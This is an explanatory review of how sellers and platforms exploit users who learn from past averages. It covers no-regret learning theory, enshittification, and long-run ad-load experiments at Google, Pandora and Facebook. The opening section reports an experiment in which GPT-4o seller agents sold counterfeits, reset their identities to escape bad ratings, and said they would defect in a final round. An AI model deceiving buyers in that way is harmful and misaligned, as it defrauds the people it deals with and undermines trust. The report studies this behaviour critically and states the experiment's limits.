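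In every round, the researchers asked each seller questions outside the game and kept the answers out of its memory. When asked to imagine that this was the final round and that their reputation was about to disappear, all ten sellers said they would switch to low quality, in every round of all five runs. On average, 63% of answers favoured resetting the seller's identity to escape bad ratings, and 43% favoured selling low quality at the start, when buyers knew nothing about the sellers. Only 16% favoured cheating while ratings were delayed.

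The questions were hypothetical, offered only two answers each, and were far from neutral. The option to switch to low quality mentioned maximising profit, which was the sellers' only goal. It did not mention that the goods would be falsely labelled, although the alternative was to "remain Honest". The identity question described all sellers as having already committed fraud, whether or not they had.

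In the same experiment, sellers cheated without being told to. They listed an average of 132 counterfeits per run, or 26% of all items, and reset their identities about 11 times. There is less evidence that they carried out their stated plan to defect at the end. Their written reasoning about counterfeits focused more on deception in rounds eight to ten, but the published figures for each round show no late surge in low-quality goods. Output of these goods was highest in the first round, at about 48 items, and then stayed between 10 and 13. These figures come from a separate set of runs and include low-quality goods that were honestly labelled.

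Sellers also had no real reason to protect their ratings. Buyers had far more money than they could spend and bought every item on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. As Lei and colleagues acknowledge, a perfectly rational seller would have sold only counterfeits from the first round. The GPT-4o sellers were much more honest, perhaps because their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The experiment therefore shows that these sellers sometimes cheat, but it can't show how well reputation restrains them.

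**Deposits.** In another version of the market, sellers could choose to back any listing with a deposit, which was $8 for goods advertised as high quality. A buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the deposit. A successful challenge would turn the seller's $6 profit on a counterfeit into a $2 loss, and the buyer's $4 loss into a $3 gain.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and optional deposits | Change |
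|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 | +32% |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 | +91% |
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 | −69% |
| All items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 | +29% |

Counterfeits fell from about 13% of sales without deposits to 3% with them. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 21.5 and 9.4. The ratings-only market also had far fewer counterfeits here than in the experiment on intentions, so five runs give only a rough estimate of how often these sellers cheat.

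Sellers earned more because they produced more genuine high-quality goods, an average of 365 per run instead of 216. The threat of losing a deposit may have influenced them, but no seller seems to have actually lost one, since the reported totals are exactly what sellers and buyers would have earned without any forfeits. The 14 remaining counterfeits, for example, brought in $84, or the full $6 each. Sellers must have offered them without a deposit, or buyers failed to challenge them.

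The payoffs also don't explain why sellers became more honest. Since buyers bought everything, a seller could have kept selling counterfeits without a deposit. Perhaps just reading about the penalty changed how GPT-4o approached the task. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with human buyers and language-model sellers in which deposits also reduced cheating.

Under financial pressure, deposits reduced counterfeiting least when the pressure came from a price war. The researchers posted messages to the sellers about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. Deposits reduced counterfeits from 7.4 per run to none under the higher fees, from 9.6 to 1.0 under the loan payment, and from 9.8 to 8.0 in the price war.

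GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models could behave better or worse. A more capable model might notice sooner that bad ratings don't hurt sellers in this market, while a model with different training might refuse to sell counterfeits. Lei and colleagues plan a version in which buyers have less to spend, so sellers have to compete for them and can lose a sale because of a bad rating.

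## Users who judge a service by its past average

In most reputation models, customers infer a shop's motives from its record. Many people may simply add up how well the shop has treated them so far and compare that with the alternatives. A shop can profit by serving such customers well at first and exploiting them later, even if leaving is free and nobody is trying to guess what type of shop they face.

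### Regret and mean-based learning

Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what the best single option would have earned over the same period. Suppose a customer gained $300 from 100 purchases at one shop, but would have gained $340 by using a rival every time. The customer's regret is $40, or 40 cents per purchase.

Computer scientists call an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the payoffs are. One standard method, exponential weights, picks each option with a probability that rises with the option's total payoff so far. With two options and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is below 0.017 per round, according to a bound in Hartline's review *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026).

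Exponential weights is also "mean-based", a term introduced in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). A mean-based learner almost never picks an option whose total is well below the best total. More exactly, over T rounds and for some small number δ, the learner picks an option with probability at most δ if its total is more than δT behind another's. Many popular no-regret algorithms have this property.

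### A free item that later costs 1

We can adapt an example from Braverman and colleagues to an advertiser who can buy one advertising slot from a website in each of 1,200 rounds. The slot is worth 1/4 to the advertiser in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them, and 1 in the remaining quarter. The advertiser learns separately for each value, so it keeps three records.

If the website charges one price throughout, it can earn at most 300. A price of 1/4 sells all 1,200 slots, a price of 1/2 sells 600, and a price of 1 sells 300, so each brings in 300. With T slots, the maximum is T/4.

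Now suppose the website gives the slots away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 per slot after that. The advertiser can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the slot at that round's price, which it learns only afterwards. It bids 1 as long as its total gain so far from bidding 1, calculated at the slot's current value, is above zero.

| Value of the slot | Gain in the free half | Loss per slot afterwards | When it stops buying | Total paid |
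|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75 | 3/4 | Round 800 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 75 | 1/2 | Round 1,200 | 150 |
| 1 | 150 | 0 | Never | 150 |

For example, when the slot is worth 1/4, the advertiser gets 300 free slots and gains 75. It then loses 3/4 on each slot it buys, so another 100 purchases, over 200 rounds, use up the gain. When the slot is worth 1/2, the gain lasts exactly until the end. The website earns 400 in total, or T/3.

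The advertiser could have declined at any time at no cost. If it had stopped bidding at the halfway point whenever the slot was worth less than 1, it would have kept a gain of 150, all of which it instead loses. Yet it has no regret, because regret compares its result only with fixed options, and stopping halfway is not one. Never buying would also have left it with zero at the two lower values, and always buying would have been no better.

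The website earns an extra 100, but the advertiser gains as much as it would have under a fixed price of 1/2, which is nothing at the two lower values and 150 at the highest. In the free rounds, the advertiser uses slots that it would otherwise have gone without, and the website then takes back everything the advertiser gained from them.

Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller can collect much more, almost the entire value of the item, from a mean-based buyer by offering more bids, each with its own period of generous terms followed by a period of bad ones. In the example, the item is worth an average of 1/2 per round, so the seller could collect nearly 600 over 1,200 rounds. The seller can fix the schedule in advance and doesn't need to know how much the buyer values the item.

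### Why a good past keeps people paying

A shop that serves a mean-based user well at first can exploit that user later, because the user judges it by its past average. Suppose a customer gained $5 from each of 30 honest recommendations compared with shopping elsewhere. If the kettle shop then starts giving advice that costs the customer $15 each time, the customer will follow it for ten more purchases before the total gain of $150 falls to zero. Twice as many honest recommendations would have let the shop give twice as many bad ones. In the earlier worked example, the shop had to wait for customers to become attached, but here they keep following its advice because of their own past results with it.

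This behaviour isn't obviously foolish. As Braverman and colleagues point out, a buyer who is suddenly overcharged can't tell whether the high price is the new norm or an anomaly. A user who left after every bad result would often abandon good services because of bad luck.

Relying on past averages can also make users slow to find the best alternative. In a game that Hartline analyses, one of a learner's three options would have lost it 1 per round in the first half but would gain it 1 per round in the second. A mean-based learner avoids this option until the very end, because the early losses still lower the option's average. Similarly, a user may have rejected a rival assistant two years ago for good reasons that no longer apply.

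### Learning rules that resist exploitation

The advertiser had the information it needed to do better. By round 800 it had learned to stop bidding when the slot was worth 1/4, but it kept bidding when the slot was worth 1/2. If it had stopped bidding at both values then, it would have kept a gain of 50 from the rounds when the slot was worth 1/2, instead of losing it all.

Braverman and colleagues turn this into a learning rule. At each value, the buyer bids so that, in hindsight, it would have gained little by always making the same bid or by bidding as though its value were lower. Against this buyer, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price. This is because such a buyer would have no reason to misstate its value in an auction where buyers report their values, and when a single buyer has no reason to misstate its value, the most profitable way to sell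 to it is at a fixed price.

A similar idea works in many other settings. A learner has "swap regret" if it would have done better by choosing a particular alternative every time it used a given option, for example by going to a rival every time it followed the shop's advice. Hartline explains that a learner with no swap regret keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it used each option. When it switches options, it starts collecting fresh evidence, so old averages don't mislead it. In games where both sides' payoffs are fixed and known, an opponent can't gain in the long run by varying its behaviour against such a learner. More complicated games need a stricter standard. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) identifies one, having no "profile swap regret", and proves that a learner resists this kind of manipulation if and only if it meets that standard.

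These rules used to be slow or complicated. Two papers from 2026 show that a simple change is enough for auctions. The algorithm adjusts how often it makes each bid across all the values it might have. It scores a bid by how much profit would change if it made that bid slightly more often, rather than by adding up how well the bid has done. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any no-regret algorithm becomes resistant when it learns from these scores, even with several bidders and an auctioneer who changes the format every round. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar result for a single buyer who doesn't know in advance how its values are distributed. The paper also constructs a case in which a buyer does better than any fixed strategy and the seller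 still earns well above the fixed-price revenue, so low regret alone is poor evidence that a user is safe.

Protecting each user separately may not protect them as a group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace owner who faces many sellers, each with its own learning algorithm. Even if no seller has swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them together. The researchers construct algorithms that prevent this, but they must solve a hard equilibrium problem in every round. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method exists for games in general.

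### Buyers who never risk overpaying

The free-then-expensive schedule works only if the advertiser will bid 1 for a slot worth 1/4. If the advertiser never bids more than the slot is worth, the website can still beat the best fixed price, but by less. Its best plan is then to lower its prices over time.

In Braverman and colleagues' example, a bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2. A bid of 1/4 wins nothing for the first 400 rounds, then wins at a price of 1/4. When the slot is worth 1, the advertiser bids 1/2 throughout. The lower bid would earn it more per slot from round 401, but the total from that bid wouldn't catch up until round 1,200. The website earns 350, compared with 300 from a fixed price and 400 from the free-then-expensive schedule. The advertiser is like a customer who stays on an old phone tariff after the company introduces a cheaper one.

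This limit protects people who can see both the price and the quality before they buy. It gives less protection to someone taking advice. The kettle shop's customer can refuse to pay more than $45, but can't tell in advance whether following a recommendation will be worth the cost.

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) studies a sender who decides what information to reveal to a receiver, who then chooses what to do. In one example, the sender can gain nothing on average from a receiver who correctly interprets each message, but can gain about 1/2 per round from a mean-based receiver. This shows that mean-based learners can be exploited through information as well as prices, though the example is constructed and doesn't measure how much real advisers could gain.

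### Paying well and then paying nothing

The same pattern can arise when the learner is a worker. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which each success is worth 1 to an employer, who can see successes but not effort. High effort costs the worker 1/2 and always succeeds, medium effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and no effort costs nothing and never succeeds. The best fixed contract earns the employer 1/3 per round.

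The employer does better by paying slightly more than 2/3 per success for the first half and nothing for the second. At first the worker chooses high effort and gains about 1/6 per round. When the pay stops, high effort loses 1/2 per round and medium effort only 1/6, so the worker drops to medium effort. Medium effort keeps looking worthwhile until the end because of what it would have earned in the first half. The employer averages 5/12 per round, 25% more than under the best fixed contract, and the worker's total gain is about zero.

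This kind of exploitation can leave the learner better off overall. Guruganesh and colleagues show that in some contract problems, both the employer and the learner do better than under the employer's best fixed contract, because the learner's generous early pay outweighs its later losses.

The employer's advantage also depends on knowing when the relationship will end. If it could end at any time within a wide enough range, the employer can't guarantee itself much more than the best fixed contract would earn. An employer that switches too late has paid for goodwill it never uses, and if it switches too early, the worker stops trying while the relationship still has time to run. Most shops don't know how long a customer will stay, so they probably can't get the full gains in these examples.

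### How far the weakness extends

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies "follow the regularised leader", a wide family of learning rules that includes exponential weights. These rules favour options with high total payoffs so far but avoid jumping too quickly to a single one. The paper considers zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, and assumes an opponent who knows the game and the learner's rule.

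A slow learner loses to its opponent while it is still working out which options are bad. A fast learner avoids most of this loss, but in most randomly generated games the opponent can alternate between two strategies to keep the learner switching at the wrong moments. The learner loses least at an intermediate speed, where its total loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds it loses on the order of 100, or about 0.01 per round, and the loss per round keeps shrinking. So the opponent can exploit the learner in most of these games, but the loss is far smaller than in the auction example, where the seller takes a fixed share of the buyer's value in every round.

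A seller's algorithm may also have trouble finding the best way to exploit a learner. Zhao cites a proof that computing a nearly optimal manipulation of exponential weights is NP-hard in general games, so no known method is fast in every case. A simple schedule of good terms followed by bad ones is much easier to find. To time the switch for each customer, a Q-learning shop would need data showing roughly how much that customer has gained so far.

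### Providers who compete for a learning user

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how competition can fail to solve the problem, even when users compare providers' totals and can switch to a better one. In its model, a user picks one provider each round, and that provider receives some value and decides how much of it to pass on.

Suppose one provider can deliver a value of 1 per round and the other 0.8. If they compete, the better one passes on slightly more than 0.8 to the user, wins nearly all the business and keeps about 0.2 per round. If neither passes on anything, a user running a standard low-regret algorithm picks them about equally often. The better provider then averages about 0.5 per round and the other 0.4, so both earn more than they would by competing. The user gets nothing but has no regret, because neither provider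 ever offered anything better.

The providers don't need to communicate or even see each other's offers. In the proof, the provider less likely to be picked next passes on a tiny amount to win back its share, while the other passes on nothing. If the shares drift too far apart, the provider that is behind starts passing on everything, which penalizes its rival for taking more than half.

Braverman and colleagues prove that this kind of arrangement can be stable against any low-regret user, but not that providers would arrive at it. They leave open whether such a user does well in other stable outcomes, if any exist. Their proof requires the providers to predict how likely the user is to pick each of them, which would be hard in a real market.

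A user can do much better by committing to a different rule. The user asks each provider how much value it can deliver on average, then requires the best one to pass on as much as the second-best could deliver. If the chosen provider falls short even once, it loses the user's business, except for a few rounds at the end that reward providers for answering truthfully. In the example, the user gets about 0.8 per round. The rule works only if providers believe the threat and the value they can deliver doesn't change over time.

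### Whether real users learn this way

The best evidence on how people learn in such settings comes from advertising auctions. Braverman and colleagues cite a study by Nekipelov and others, which found that most bidders on Microsoft's search engine Bing behaved consistently with no-regret learning. Hartline reports that models based on low regret predicted behaviour in several laboratory experiments better than classical models did, and that they also better predicted how bidders in online advertising auctions would respond to changed conditions.

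These studies make it plausible that people are no-regret learners, but they don't show that people are mean-based. A buyer who uses one of the resistant rules also has low regret and would pass the same test. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to measure how quickly people leave a service that gets worse after a long good record.

Software may fit the theory more closely than people do. Zhao notes that advertisers increasingly use automated bidding agents built with no-regret techniques. If a shopping agent used exponential weights to choose between shops, a shop could exploit the agent's memory in the way described above, and the agent's owner might see only a good average. The agent's developer could prevent this by choosing a rule that resists such exploitation. An agent built on a language model may not follow any such rule, so we can't use the theorems to predict how it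 would respond.

Many people also think ahead about how an algorithm will use their behaviour, which a mean-based learner never does. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a custom-built music player. They told some participants that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Participants also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end. Nearly half reported acting strategically on real platforms, for example by ignoring songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

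This is good evidence that users adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, since the researchers assigned the descriptions at random. But the participants were trying to help the system learn their tastes. Someone who manages a music feed carefully may still fail to notice that an assistant's advice has slowly got worse.

Strategic users also make it harder for a company to predict the effects of changing its policy. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a platform that learns from users who know how its algorithm works. The users' strategic behaviour can help the platform in the short term if both sides want similar things. But because of that behaviour, data collected under one algorithm do not show how the same users would behave under another.

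A user who plans ahead can exploit a learning seller. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, describe a buyer who refuses every price above a few cents. A seller with an ordinary no-regret algorithm concludes that higher prices earn nothing and lowers its price, even if the buyer would have paid much more. Amin and colleagues design pricing algorithms that limit this loss when the buyer is impatient, but prove that no algorithm can prevent a large loss if the buyer values future purchases as much as present ones. The tactic suits an advertiser who buys thousands of slots a day from the same seller. A shopper who needs a kettle this week can't wait for the price to fall, and one person's refusals would hardly affect an algorithm that sets a single price for millions of customers.

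## Advertising-funded platforms: theory and long-run experiments

Advertisers fund most search engines and social networks, and many music services. Users of such a service don't see a price increase when it gets worse. The platform earns more by showing more ads, giving advertisers better access to its users, or charging them more for the access they already have. Several platforms have measured how users react to such changes over a year or more.

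### Why users pay nothing

In a two-sided market, a platform connects two groups, such as advertisers and readers, at least one of which wants to reach the other. Neither group has much reason to join first. The usual solution, as the economist Belleflamme describes it in *“Enshittification”, Explained*, is for the platform to pick one group as "bait", offer it very generous terms, and earn its money from the other.

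Suppose an app that compares household goods costs $1 a month per user to run. It would have 100,000 users if it were free and would lose 20,000 of them for each dollar it charged per month. Without advertisers, its most profitable price is $3, which brings in 40,000 users and a profit of $80,000 a month. If kettle makers and other advertisers will pay $6 a month for each user they can reach, the most profitable price is zero. The app then has 100,000 users and makes a monthly profit of $500,000, compared with $320,000 at the $3 price.

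If each user brought in $8, the app would profit most by paying users $1 a month, though a real company would offer extra features or fewer ads instead of cash. Users get these good terms because advertisers want to reach them, and the app may offer worse terms once users would stay anyway.

### Doctorow's stages

In Doctorow's account of enshittification, platforms first treat users well, then treat them worse to please business customers, and finally treat those customers worse to keep the value for themselves, after which the platforms die. A hypothetical social network shows how the value moves. Each user gets $10 a month of value from friends' posts, and each ad causes the user 50 cents' worth of annoyance and is worth $1 to the advertiser.

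| Per user per month | User's gain | Advertisers' gain | Platform's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ads at 50 cents each | $9 | $1 | $1 | $11 |
| 10 ads at 50 cents each | $5 | $5 | $5 | $15 |
| 10 ads at 95 cents each | $5 | $0.50 | $9.50 | $15 |

The first change takes $4 from the user, and the second takes $4.50 from advertisers. If another network offered the user $6 of value, a user who could switch freely would leave after the first change, but a user whose friends all stayed might not. Advertisers then accept the higher price because they can't reach those users elsewhere.

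Search advertising provides good evidence of the last step. In August 2024, a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results. Slides in the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quote the court's finding that Google had profitably raised the price of these ads well above the competitive level. The court also found that the product had got worse for advertisers, who received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching.

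Doctorow's last stage, the platform's death, has less support. Krugman's *The General Theory of Enshittification* applies the same logic to any business with network effects, using a small model. In the model, the company offers a good deal while its customer base grows, then raises its price in one sudden jump. It survives because the increase is only large enough to stop the growth, not to drive customers away. Krugman observes that Facebook's user base has so far levelled off rather than collapsed.

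Belleflamme (2025), in *Are digital platforms bound to decay?*, examines the whole thesis. He agrees that platforms favour different groups at different times and that one platform often becomes dominant and abuses its position. Since users often pay nothing, this abuse tends to lower quality instead, for example through cluttered feeds, biased rankings or weak security. But he rejects the claim that a platform can take all the value, because users help to create that value and take it with them if they leave. Some large platforms have maintained or improved their service, and many others have become worse but remain profitable.

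In Belleflamme's view, a generous start followed by tougher terms can be acceptable if the total value keeps growing. The real danger to users is a poor early bargain followed by heavy extraction. But growing total value is a weak safeguard, because in the table it rises from $11 to $15 while the user loses $4.

Belleflamme also argues that competition can cause decline. In China, the food-delivery companies Meituan, Ele.me and JD.com spent billions on discounts. Customers were delighted at first, but the companies squeezed restaurants and riders and reduced their own profits. In such competition, platforms lower service quality to pay for attracting customers, and a shortage of riders soon makes the service worse for diners too. This can happen without anyone being locked in, and it may not be profitable, so a decline in quality does not by itself show that a platform has found a profitable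 way to exploit people.

### Losing the best contributors

Users of a social network also produce what other users come for. Zhang (2025), in *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content*, models two platforms whose quality depends on who posts there. A user's benefit from a platform is

Q + βn − a,

where Q is the average quality of its posts, n is its share of all users, and a is its level of advertising. The weight β, which varies evenly between 0 and 1 across users, measures how much a person cares about the platform's size relative to its quality. Zhang assumes that people who care most about quality also write the best posts. The strength of that link is λ, the difference in quality between the posts of users at the two extremes.

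Suppose λ is 0.1 and the smaller platform shows no ads. If the larger platform sets its advertising at 0.03, it keeps 90% of all users. The 10% who leave have the lowest β, so the platform loses its best contributors first. At 0.075 it keeps 75% of users. Above 0.075 it keeps nobody, because each departure makes it smaller and the others stayed because of its size. Its revenue, a × n, rises until just before this point, so it gives little warning of the collapse.

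The model does not represent time, but Zhang tests which outcomes are stable by letting users choose in rounds, each time judging the platforms by who used them in the previous round. The same rule shows how a collapse could unfold. If the larger platform raises its advertising from 0.03 to 0.08, its share falls from 90% to 84% in the first round and 77% by the fourth. It then loses about a percentage point a round, reaching 71% after ten rounds. By round 13 its share is 56%, and in round 14 all its remaining users leave. A company that stopped measuring after ten rounds would conclude that it had lost about a fifth of its users and more than doubled its revenue.

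Zhang's model is theoretical, and its advertising levels don't correspond to actual numbers of ads. In practice, a platform could also protect itself by showing fewer ads to its best contributors. But the more a platform depends on these contributors, the less advertising it can carry. The limit in this example is 1/8 − λ/2, which falls from 0.075 to 0.025 if λ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

### Google users who learned to ignore ads

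Google's researchers found that poor ads can reduce revenue later even when no users leave. People who often see poor ads learn to skip ads altogether, which the researchers call "ads blindness". Suppose 1,000 searches show two ads each and people click on 5% of the ads, for 100 clicks. A third ad per search raises this to 150 clicks at first. If the extra ads are bad enough that the click rate later falls to 3%, clicks drop to 90, and Google earns less than it did with two ads because its search advertisers generally pay by the click.

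This learning is hard to measure, because a group that sees more ads will click differently even if it has learned nothing. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One is to show two randomly chosen groups different ads, usually for about three months, and then show both the same ads. Any difference in how they click in the second period must come from what they learned in the first.

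The other solution gives results while the test is still running. Each day, Google shows the new ads to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the old ones, and compares this group with people who have been seeing the new ads for weeks. Both groups see the same ads that day, but only the second has had time to learn. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at a similar rate each time.

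Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people became more willing to click after seeing relevant ads that led to good pages, and less willing after seeing poor ones. The researchers built a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from measures available in a short test. Google could then include estimated future losses when choosing between versions, a correction that a company running short A/B tests needs.

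In response to these results, Google changed how it ranks search ads in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business. Google had evidently been showing more mobile ads than served its own interest, as one would expect of a company that relied on short tests.

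### Twenty-one months of extra ads on Pandora

Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran a much longer test of people's willingness to listen at all. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyse almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016 in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. Pandora randomly assigned some of them to nine groups, with three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Each person stayed in the same group throughout, and new listeners joined the groups as they signed up.

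Listeners actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour, because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser for each slot and changed the schedule only in its mobile apps. By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1%. About 40% of the decline came from people who had stopped listening and 42% from people who listened on fewer days. The remaining 18% came from people who listened for less time on the days they used Pandora.

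The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. In the first month or so, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, and by the end it reduced listening by 0.07%. A short test would have missed about two-thirds of the reduction.

Even the full effect was small. The group with the heaviest schedule heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and listened for 3% less time in the final month, so it heard about 34% more ads in total. More ads would have raised revenue unless advertisers paid much less for each one. The researchers can't discuss what Pandora should do, under their agreement with the company, and they don't report what it decided.

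Extra ads also pushed some people to pay $4.99 a month for the version without ads. For every 1,000 listeners, one more ad per hour produced about 1.4 more subscribers and 3.4 fewer active listeners. People aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger people were more likely to leave. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later experiment on seven million Pandora users, in which the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months but the effect on listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore measure the full effect on subscriptions but only part of the effect on listening.

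Goli and colleagues also estimated the effect of ads without the experiment, using the 18 million listeners who received Pandora's normal schedule. Standard statistical methods, applied to these listeners' data from the final month, overstated the loss of listening time by a factor of 1.7 to 5.5. Part of the reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad, so Pandora runs out of ads for its heaviest listeners. Their low ad load is a result of heavy listening, but in the data it looks like the cause. An algorithm that learned only from such records would greatly overestimate how many people ads drove away, and might play fewer ads than would be most profitable.

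### Notifications and feed ranking

Facebook and YouTube have found changes whose long-run effect was the opposite of their short-run effect. Facebook's data scientists noticed that sending fewer notifications pleased users but reduced how often they visited. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), they kept a test running for a year, sending one group only a few of the most relevant notifications. Visits slowly recovered and then exceeded those of the comparison group. The team recommended the change to other companies.

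Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected similar results after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Most platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will click, comment or keep watching. Many also add a quality score, which lowers the position of clickbait or spam.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
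|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Fewer visits | More visits after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality scores from its ranking | About 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Less activity overall after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |

In each case, the version that treated users worse looked better only at first. The platforms broadly acted on this finding, since YouTube still uses predictions of sensationalist content in its ranking and Facebook kept its quality scores for most users. But the evidence for the two ranking tests is second-hand. The Facebook results come from leaked documents and a 2023 book, and the YouTube result comes from an engineer quoted in another book.

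Ranking by engagement increases use even over long periods, so platforms haven't simply mistaken a short-term gain for a long-term one. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed that mostly showed the newest posts first, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months in 2020. A group of Twitter users who had kept a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with a ranked feed.

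More use doesn't prove that people are better off, though. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's observation that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. Surveys of general satisfaction or well-being rarely help a company detect this, because even big changes to ranking usually have too small an effect on the answers to show up in a typical experiment. Platforms learn more by asking about a particular post, for example whether it was worth the user's time, and several now use predicted answers in their rankings.

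To reduce notifications, a platform also has to work out who depends on them. Engineers at Meta (2022) explain that many active Instagram users would see their friends' stories without a notification, but that others are active only because they get one. The engineers therefore estimate how each person's activity would change without notifications, and use the estimate to spare people unnecessary interruptions. A platform could use a similar estimate to identify people who wouldn't use it less if it made their service worse.

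### Facebook with the ads removed

Most of these tests were of systems that are now about ten years old. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test that didn't need Facebook's cooperation. The researchers recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension on their computers. The extension hid 82% of the ads for one randomly chosen group.

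Over six weeks, these users spent 6% more time on Facebook than a comparison group. The effect on their overall use stayed small during another 13 weeks. Their use of rival platforms hardly changed, and they asked for no more money than before to give up Facebook for a month.

That response is about as weak as Pandora's, at roughly 0.07% more time for each 1% fewer ads. Facebook has kept some users out of its other experiments for years, and in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how researchers used this group to study the effect of advertising over nine years. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that this experiment found a response of 0.094%. The three results come from different periods and methods, so their agreement is good evidence that people don't cut back much when ads increase.

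Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that Facebook's reliance on advertising does not seem to reflect exploitation. In their simulations, a subscription-funded Facebook earned about the same profit but left users worse off, because people mind seeing ads much less than paying money. If ads made Facebook much less valuable, people who stopped seeing them should have asked for more money to give it up.

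The small change in time spent doesn't settle the question on its own, because a locked-in user would also keep using a platform that showed more ads. The answers about money are better evidence, but they cover only six weeks of computer use by people willing to install research software. The simulations also hold post quality fixed, but the paper cites earlier research showing that advertising can lead platforms to promote toxic content.

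The same data show that some users see many more ads than others. Ads made up about 13% of the average feed, and two-thirds of the daily variation came from differences between people rather than from day-to-day changes for the same person. In the researchers' model, a platform earns most by showing more ads to people who mind them less. The pattern fits that strategy but could also arise without it. On Pandora, for example, people of different ages and in different cities heard different numbers of ads because advertisers wanted to reach some groups more than others. When the extension hid the ads, Facebook did not change how many it tried to show.

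### Google's freedom to make search worse

The 2024 ruling against Google gives the strongest evidence that a platform could treat its users worse without losing money. According to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert*, the court noted an internal study which found that Google could lower the quality of its search engine without losing revenue. Google also admitted that it changes its products without worrying that users might leave. The court treated both facts as evidence of monopoly power.

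The study shows what Google could do, and the court did not have to find that Google had deliberately made search worse. Revenue is also a poor guide to how users feel, because someone who gets bad results may search again or click on an ad, and both can bring in money. A test that finds no loss may be too short to detect one, since Facebook's removal of quality scores also looked harmless after a month.

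This finding seems to conflict with Google's decision to halve its mobile ads. The likely explanation is that users punished the two kinds of bad treatment differently. Users who see poor ads can stop clicking on them without leaving Google, which immediately costs Google money, but users who get poor search results have to change search engine to punish Google, and few do. Google had paid phone makers and browser companies to make it the default, so people had to switch to use a rival, even though switching takes only a minute.

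The court has left much of this arrangement in place. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that the exclusive distribution agreements made Google's conduct illegal. But in September 2025 the judge allowed Google to keep paying to be the default and did not order it to sell its Chrome browser, according to PBS's *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case*. Google pays Apple alone more than $20 billion a year.

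### Why the results differ

Users react more when leaving is easy. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer with a personal website, switched its ads on and off in randomly ordered two-day blocks for most of 2017. The ads would have been worthwhile if they had reduced traffic by about 3%, but the estimated reduction was 9.7%. Readers of an essay site have no friends or stored history there to keep them. The estimate is rough because the test covered only 288 days on one site, but it is far larger than any effect Pandora or Facebook measured from showing users a few more ads.

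The length of the test also matters. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and measure the combined effect of many features over six to twelve months. On Pandora, even a year was barely long enough. Companies now adding ads to chatbots must also decide how long to test.

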